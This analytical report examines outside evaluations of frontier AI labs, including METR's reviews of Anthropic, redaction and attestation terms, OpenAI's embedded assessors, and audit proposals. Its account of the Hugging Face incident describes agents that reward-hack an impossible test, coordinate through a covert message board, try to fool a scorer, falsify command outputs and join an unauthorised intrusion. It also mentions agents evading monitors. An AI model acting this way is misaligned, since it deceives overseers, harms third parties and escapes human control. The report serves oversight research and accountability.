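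Readers can tell from a redaction that something is missing, but they get no such sign when a developer leaves information out of a report entirely. An evaluator who may comment only on redactions will therefore miss much of what a developer withholds, as METR's experience in March had already suggested. METR had judged the five redacted passages, but not the facts that Anthropic shared in correspondence and never put in the report.

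### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

In the reviews described so far, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote the argument itself, using evidence supplied by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

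The procedure had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
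3. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. It could cut facts or have METR present them without naming the company.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

This order gives a company less control than a veto does, because the company has to decide whether to release each fact before it knows exactly how METR will use it or what the other companies have disclosed. The company can still guess, because it has read METR's private report on its own models. If it disliked a conclusion, it could refuse to release the facts behind it. METR could then publish the conclusion, but with less support.

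Anonymity also helps, because a company that would not admit to a weak safeguard might let METR write that one of the four companies had it. The public then learns that the problem exists, but not which company to press about it.

The biggest concession let any company leave without METR mentioning it, as long as the company had not yet approved any non-public information for the report. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot rule out that another took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a series of such reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

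METR was unusually frank about these weaknesses. It depends on good relationships with the companies, and it admitted that this had affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also decided which missing facts were important enough to mention. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note every removal in the report.

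METR organised the evidence around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for small deployments, but lacked the means to make these hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. No company's own risk report could have supported a conclusion about all four companies, and METR could not have tested unreleased models without being given access.

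### Amodei's pledge and the terms that followed

In September 2026, Amodei pledged publication "without editorial control" and called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It asked that evaluators have expertise, hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition, but it relies on access for its most important work, which is also a kind of dependence. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators.

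Such access carries some risk for Anthropic. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive. To limit leaks, METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers who work on them, and those researchers refer to the models only by codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

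METR's first review after the announcement came out five days later, on terms that contradicted Amodei's pledge because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. This was probably due to timing rather than bad faith, since METR had agreed to do the review before the announcement and expected different terms in future. Anthropic made no redactions. METR adjusted some wording and a method in response to comments during the company's review, but changed none of its conclusions.

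By 5 November the terms had improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. On a narrow reading, that fulfils Amodei's pledge, which promised freedom to publish key findings but not the release of all the evidence for them.

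But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whether or not a rival or a criminal could use it, so it could have removed an embarrassing fact as easily as a training secret. METR's right to report the redactions makes this less tempting, because readers would at least learn that something important was missing, though they would have to trust METR's account of why it was removed.

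### What the withheld examples changed

The October review examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version ran to 186 pages, and the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds. The second argument depends partly on monitoring.

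In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, so they had much less access than the METR team that was studying Anthropic's research at the time. Yet their review provides the most direct evidence of what a confidential document can add, because the internal version contained withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Even a careful reader of the published report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

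METR's best guess was still that the overall risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training than a reader of the public report might. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low determines how long the reassurance lasts. If the reason is good monitoring, a somewhat more capable model may be safe too, but if it is the models' limited ability, each new model weakens the case. A panel with only the public report could have reached METR's verdict on the July models and then wrongly expected it to hold for the next ones.

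To make this correction, METR needed only the report without the cuts, not employee-level access or a copy of the model. Readers learned that they should trust the monitoring less, but they could not see the examples to judge how much less.

### A factor just below two

The second part of the August report that METR reviewed covered automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with METR's account of the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

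METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below two and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. But Anthropic's statement was not false, and the company had some reason for caution because it believed the estimate was probably too high.

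The difference also affected a safety decision. Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

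### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review alongside the assessment of research acceleration, for which it had the deepest access in the series. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Its work began a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before the announcement of employee-like access.

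METR says it also saw other information, including metrics from different stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI, but was very unsure of this.

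The main evidence it could publish was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On Anthropic's version, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

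The scores of unreleased models made a difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. An outside panel without those scores could have used the same statistical method and reached a different answer.

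Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as limits that might stop AI from speeding up research much further. That analysis would help readers predict what will happen next year more than the estimate for last year would.

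Anthropic's reason is good but limited. If a competitor learned how the company divides its computing power between kinds of training, and how well each kind works, it could copy the most successful approach. A safety report that helped other companies catch up would also be a concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

Anthropic could remove five passages from a report on sabotage and leave most of the argument intact. But in a report on how quickly a company is improving its models, the evidence for the conclusion is largely information a competitor would want. The same rule for redactions therefore leaves readers of that report with much less, even if Anthropic applies it in good faith.

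Anthropic's commercial motives are harder to infer in this case. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its models are improving twice as fast might both attract investors and alarm regulators. METR published the finding itself, but the redactions made it harder to check.

### Trusting a judgement without its grounds

METR's criticisms of Anthropic give readers some reason to trust its judgement. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, in October it marked down the company's monitoring, and in November it said that the August report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have kept quiet about these problems. But METR also agreed with Anthropic in every review that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may be because the risk was low, but readers who see only the verdicts can't tell whether METR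 was careful or lenient.

How much readers must trust METR also depends on the kind of claim. When METR reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", readers had to trust only that METR had counted correctly and was telling the truth. They had to trust METR more on the redacted evidence in November. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Independent experts would probably have disagreed about this evidence, so it most needed review by others.

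Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued for a different standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She accepted that scientists outside the companies will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but argued that these scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than have to trust the evaluators' judgement. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, though Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come fairly close to it.

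Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could take part in setting safety standards. Readers could tell good evaluators from bad ones. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately with a competitor.

How far the last reason conflicts with Anthropic's depends on the information. She wants competitors to read what the company wants to keep from them, but the two reasons often concern different facts. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help a competitor make its own agents safer, but would do little to help it train a stronger model. Anthropic's stated reason in November would not justify withholding them, though some might help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade the monitors. The conflict is much more serious for training methods and computing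 power, which were central to the November assessment.

METR can also be wrong, and its mistakes are harder to correct when the evidence is secret. In March it repeatedly withdrew or softened objections after Anthropic supplied facts it had lacked. This was sensible, but it means METR's first judgement was often incomplete. Anthropic's staff are almost the only people outside METR who can point out such gaps when the evidence is secret, and they have more reason to challenge findings that hurt the company than findings that help it. METR's unfavourable conclusions have therefore probably survived tougher criticism than its favourable ones.

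Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions in return. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and suggested that lawmakers ask for METR's full report. Lawmakers would then have the evidence behind the November estimate without needing Anthropic's permission, though they would need their own experts to interpret it.

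## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI's limits on the questions METR could investigate left larger gaps in the report than OpenAI's redactions did. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for longer assessments. One of the new assessors is already in dispute with OpenAI over what it may examine.

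### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July it agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have AI models read the records.

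Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack to a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw offered no way in, and agents with these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. One agent found that it could leave messages for the others there by creating folders with long names. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board.

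Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took only four hours to work out how ExploitGym generated its flags. Any agent could then produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, and some ruined their own runs to find out how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the cheat would have worked from the start.

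The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found that uploading a malicious dataset made the company's server return unrelated data. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Many already thought their tasks were impossible and were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

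The investigators could establish this motive because they had the raw chains of thought. Someone with only Hugging Face's server logs would probably have concluded that the agents were stealing answers to the test. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they were looking for information about the scorer.

At least 96 transcripts contained falsified commands. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one, and the falsifications rarely seemed intended to deceive people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

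### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the impossible tasks suggest that it had, but this was also the question most likely to shift blame from the models to the test.

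The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR had recently proposed a much broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report provided such facts but did not explain how the model had come to behave this way.

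OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of it. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could examine neither the earlier use nor the later compromises, so their detailed report mostly covers one week of a problem that lasted more than two months.

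The investigators also could not query the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. They could only read what the prototype had already done, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute could replay Mythos 5's attack under changed conditions. The investigators could not find out, for example, whether the prototype would have stopped if reminded that Hugging Face was a real company.

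OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. They admitted that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about the text.

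A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. Cotra's more favourable view of the report carries less weight because she helped to write it.

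The commenter's criticism is more justified about the scope than about the redactions. OpenAI allowed many embarrassing details to be published, and a paraphrase usually conveys the point of a chain of thought. But the public also needed to know why nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack for a week, and the investigators were not allowed to ask about that. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for the explanation, and the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI did engage CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

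### From Altman's pledge to the November agreements

On 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, but less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, because publishing that finding would not help anyone attack the company.

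The White House released a voluntary accord on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It asks the companies to watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders check that those controls work, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

By then the companies were negotiating with evaluators over who would control publication. Reuters reported on 13 October that one proposal in the talks was for company employees to observe the assessors as they worked. An observer could stop an assessor from copying a training method. But staff would probably be less candid about a failed safeguard with a colleague listening, and the company would learn which problems were suspected before the assessors had finished checking them.

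OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms mention access to these materials:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff |
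| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |

METR may set its own priorities within the run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment of the monitors. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise in which two researchers attacked OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its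 most capable models.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as the same kind of check on the company as the other three assessments.

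Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing power, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access at any time and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This record should help readers judge whether a refusal looks reasonable.

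Under a much more restrictive term, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found a similar tendency in another internal model, its public report could not mention it. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

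### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for "subversion", which means attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the systems that control them. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
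3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which govern what the reports can contain.

Under the first term, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Almost everything Apollo sees will be confidential, so this could cover most of the evidence. The word "request" suggests that Apollo can refuse, but the quoted terms do not specify what happens if it does. Transluce's agreement is clearer about disputes, which go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee.

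OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule protects a report's conclusions better than its evidence. If Apollo found that a training task had rewarded a model for disabling its monitor, OpenAI could not remove that finding just because it was embarrassing. But it could probably ask Apollo to remove the description of the task as a trade secret, and readers would then know about the problem but be unable to judge how serious it was. The rule is also hard to enforce, because the word "simply" allows OpenAI to request the redaction of an unfavourable finding if it also has a legitimate reason.

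Under the third term, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company confirms it in an official statement, or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the system, and the company should not have to answer for every casual remark. An attestation also makes OpenAI responsible for the statement, and a materially false one about catastrophic risk might expose the company to penalties under California's SB 53.

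The drawback is that OpenAI decides whether some of the most useful evidence can be published. Employees can still help by telling Apollo where to look, since Apollo can publish what it finds in the records. This works only if records exist and Apollo has access to them.

Finally, Apollo may describe the limits of its work. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them, name questions it could not answer, and report that OpenAI declined an attestation. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. METR has similar rights at Anthropic. The rights are most useful when Apollo knows about a redaction or refusal, and they do not help with records that nobody has mentioned.

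### If OpenAI refused an attestation

An engineer might tell Apollo that, for part of a training run, a bug made rewards depend on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic has disclosed an error of this kind. Such a bug would weaken the fourth claim, because the model might have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. Readers learn about the bug if OpenAI attests to it, and can also learn about it, subject to redactions, if Apollo finds it in the training records.

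If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no access to the relevant records, Apollo can report only that the company declined to attest to something an employee said, and that Apollo therefore could not reach a firm conclusion about the fourth claim. Readers would not learn that there was a bug. They might see the same words if the engineer had said there was no bug and OpenAI had refused because the details would reveal how it calculates rewards.

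A refusal to attest is stronger evidence of such a bug if OpenAI rarely refuses when there is no bug. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs had a bug, and OpenAI would refuse to attest for 16 of those 20 and for 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 refusals would then come from runs with a bug, so a refusal should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a bug from 20% to 50%.

If OpenAI were more secretive and refused in 64 of the 80 harmless cases, there would be 80 refusals, 16 of them from runs with a bug, and the reader's estimate would stay at 20%. A company that refused nearly everything could therefore hide a bad answer among the harmless ones.

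Apollo could make this harder by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI granted and which claims each refusal affected. Its right to describe limits seems broad enough to allow that. It could also ask OpenAI to attest to a vaguer statement, for example that an error had affected the rewards in less than 10% of training. This would give readers more information than a refusal while revealing very little to a competitor.

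### Whether the access is employee-level

Critics quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. With Slack access, assessors could see what staff say to each other about a problem before anyone writes an official account of it.

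Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee could not warn Apollo about their own manager in confidence. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR contact staff privately during its pilot review.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

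That may well be true, but it does not make the access employee-level. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that standard, even though it had good reason to present its own pilot favorably. Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord sets a much lower standard than the pledge, and OpenAI has done well by that standard.

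In early December the dispute shifted from the assignment's label to its scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

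The two sides may be describing different things. OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and records for the first stage, and it could keep that promise while selecting very little. But the four claims are about training, testing and internal use in general. If Meinke is right, Apollo could at most report that one part of one model's training did not reward subversion. That would be true but not very useful, because a bad incentive could be in any of the other parts. Apollo Research had argued in September that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose early in development, where tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

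Apollo's public complaint at least suggests that the right to describe limits works. Readers know about the problem while there is still time to fix it, and if a reassuring report appears next spring, they will know to check how much of the training it covers.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's own staff have no comparable right to talk about what they see. On 1 October, Riley (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack two months earlier.

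OpenAI says the three researchers violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

These accounts could both be true, since the researchers may have broken a legitimate rule and an assessor may still have needed the material. OpenAI's statement addresses only the first point. The company also wrote the rule, judged whether its staff had broken it and chose the penalty, so its account is weak evidence on whether the information deserved protection.

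The federal immunity for reporting suspected crimes would not cover an employee who shared documents with METR, even if METR's experts were best able to understand the documents, because METR is neither a government agency nor a law firm.

The dismissals probably make OpenAI's employees more cautious with every assessor now inside the company. Apollo's approved list helps here, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. But people who are not on it have a strong reason to keep quiet, and some of them may know about a problem that OpenAI has not thought to mention.

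### The deadline of 31 December

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

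OpenAI may argue that it has already met the deadline for auditors, since it counts the November agreements towards the accord. The word "hire" doesn't describe those agreements well, because Transluce takes no payment for its pilot and METR takes none for its assessments. The board committee may also have little to review in January, because Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of that month and Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March.

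Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the objection is sound. One company could comply by hiring an auditor who spends months examining training runs, and another by hiring a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing.

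The commitment to hire an auditor also does not specify whether the auditor must see internal models, raw chains of thought or monitoring logs, whether they may question staff in private, or whether they may publish anything. A company could meet it by giving the auditor only its written safety policies, or by giving them the access that Altman promised in September.

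## Proposals for giving access while protecting secrets

Knowing that a company has hired an auditor gives the public little basis for deciding how far to trust the result. Researchers have proposed a scale for rating how trustworthy an audit's result is, as well as physical, technical and contractual ways to let outsiders see more confidential information without leaking it.

### Levels of assurance

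Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. An AAL applies to an audit of the company and indicates which mistakes or deceptions the auditor could still have missed. AALs are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator is given when testing a model.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
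|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months | Years | Continuous |
| Access | API, several checkpoints, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Adds a partial view of internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Adds white-box access to all models, training data, any process or decision | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice |
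| Could still miss | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Entirely new ways to cheat |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It says AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment starts soon. AAL-4 is for cases where trusting the company would be too risky, such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

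The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because auditors at the lower two levels assume that the company isn't deceiving them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which was long enough for AAL-2 but would not reassure a reader who suspected the company of hiding an entire training run. An auditor would have to see far more of the company's secrets to rule that out.

### Clean rooms, clean teams and split audits

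Companies planning a merger also need to examine each other's sensitive information, even though they will go on competing if the deal fails. They often use a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space where every visit is logged and nothing can be removed. They may also appoint a clean team, whose members can see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. Patent litigation offers a precedent closer to AI. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe how reviewers read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices and cannot take copies away.

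A clean room works well against theft and bulk copying, since an adviser can't walk out with thousands of training tasks, but it does little to stop the adviser from using what they remember. Clean teams address this by limiting what people work on afterwards. For instance, an evaluator who had read Anthropic's training methods might have to stay off any assessment of OpenAI for a year. An organisation like METR, which assesses several developers, would then need separate staff for each.

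Another option is to split the audit so that no auditor learns all of the company's secrets. One could read the monitoring logs, another the training tasks and a third the security arrangements. But Brundage and colleagues warn elsewhere in their paper that an audit can be right about each part of a company and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Suppose one auditor finds a few training tasks that reward models for avoiding oversight, and another finds that the monitors miss some agents. If they could not share their findings, each might report a minor problem, and nobody would notice that the two together are serious.

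Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor combine the specialists' work and take responsibility for it. The lead would then have to either read most of the secrets or rely on the specialists. A reasonable compromise is for the specialists to give the lead their full findings, but share the evidence only when the lead asks for it.

None of this helps if the company refuses to show something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference from a refusal, which means counting it against the company, unless the company has an adequate justification. A developer could then no longer hide one bad answer among many harmless refusals without consequence.

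### How a secure enclave works

Examiners also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through a developer's API, the questions may accidentally end up in training data and inflate later models' scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it tested.

A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test works as follows:

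1. One party rents the enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running on the machine, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the examiner uploads the tests and the code that scores them, all over encrypted connections.
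4. Each party reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out sensitive passages, if the software confirms that these use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears.

Encryption prevents the cloud provider from reading the data, but it would not stop the developer's own code from copying the tests and sending them back to the developer. The fourth step addresses this risk.

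The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would probably have to work together to defeat the encryption, so it protects the weights well, along with tests that contain dangerous information about weapons or hacking. But the examiner cannot directly see which model the developer uploaded, and it could be a milder version than the one customers use. At AAL-2, auditors would therefore compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the deployed one.

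Enclaves also work only for questions that a computer can answer from material someone has already chosen to upload. An adviser could not use one, for example, to ask an engineer why a monitor was off.

### The enclave pilots

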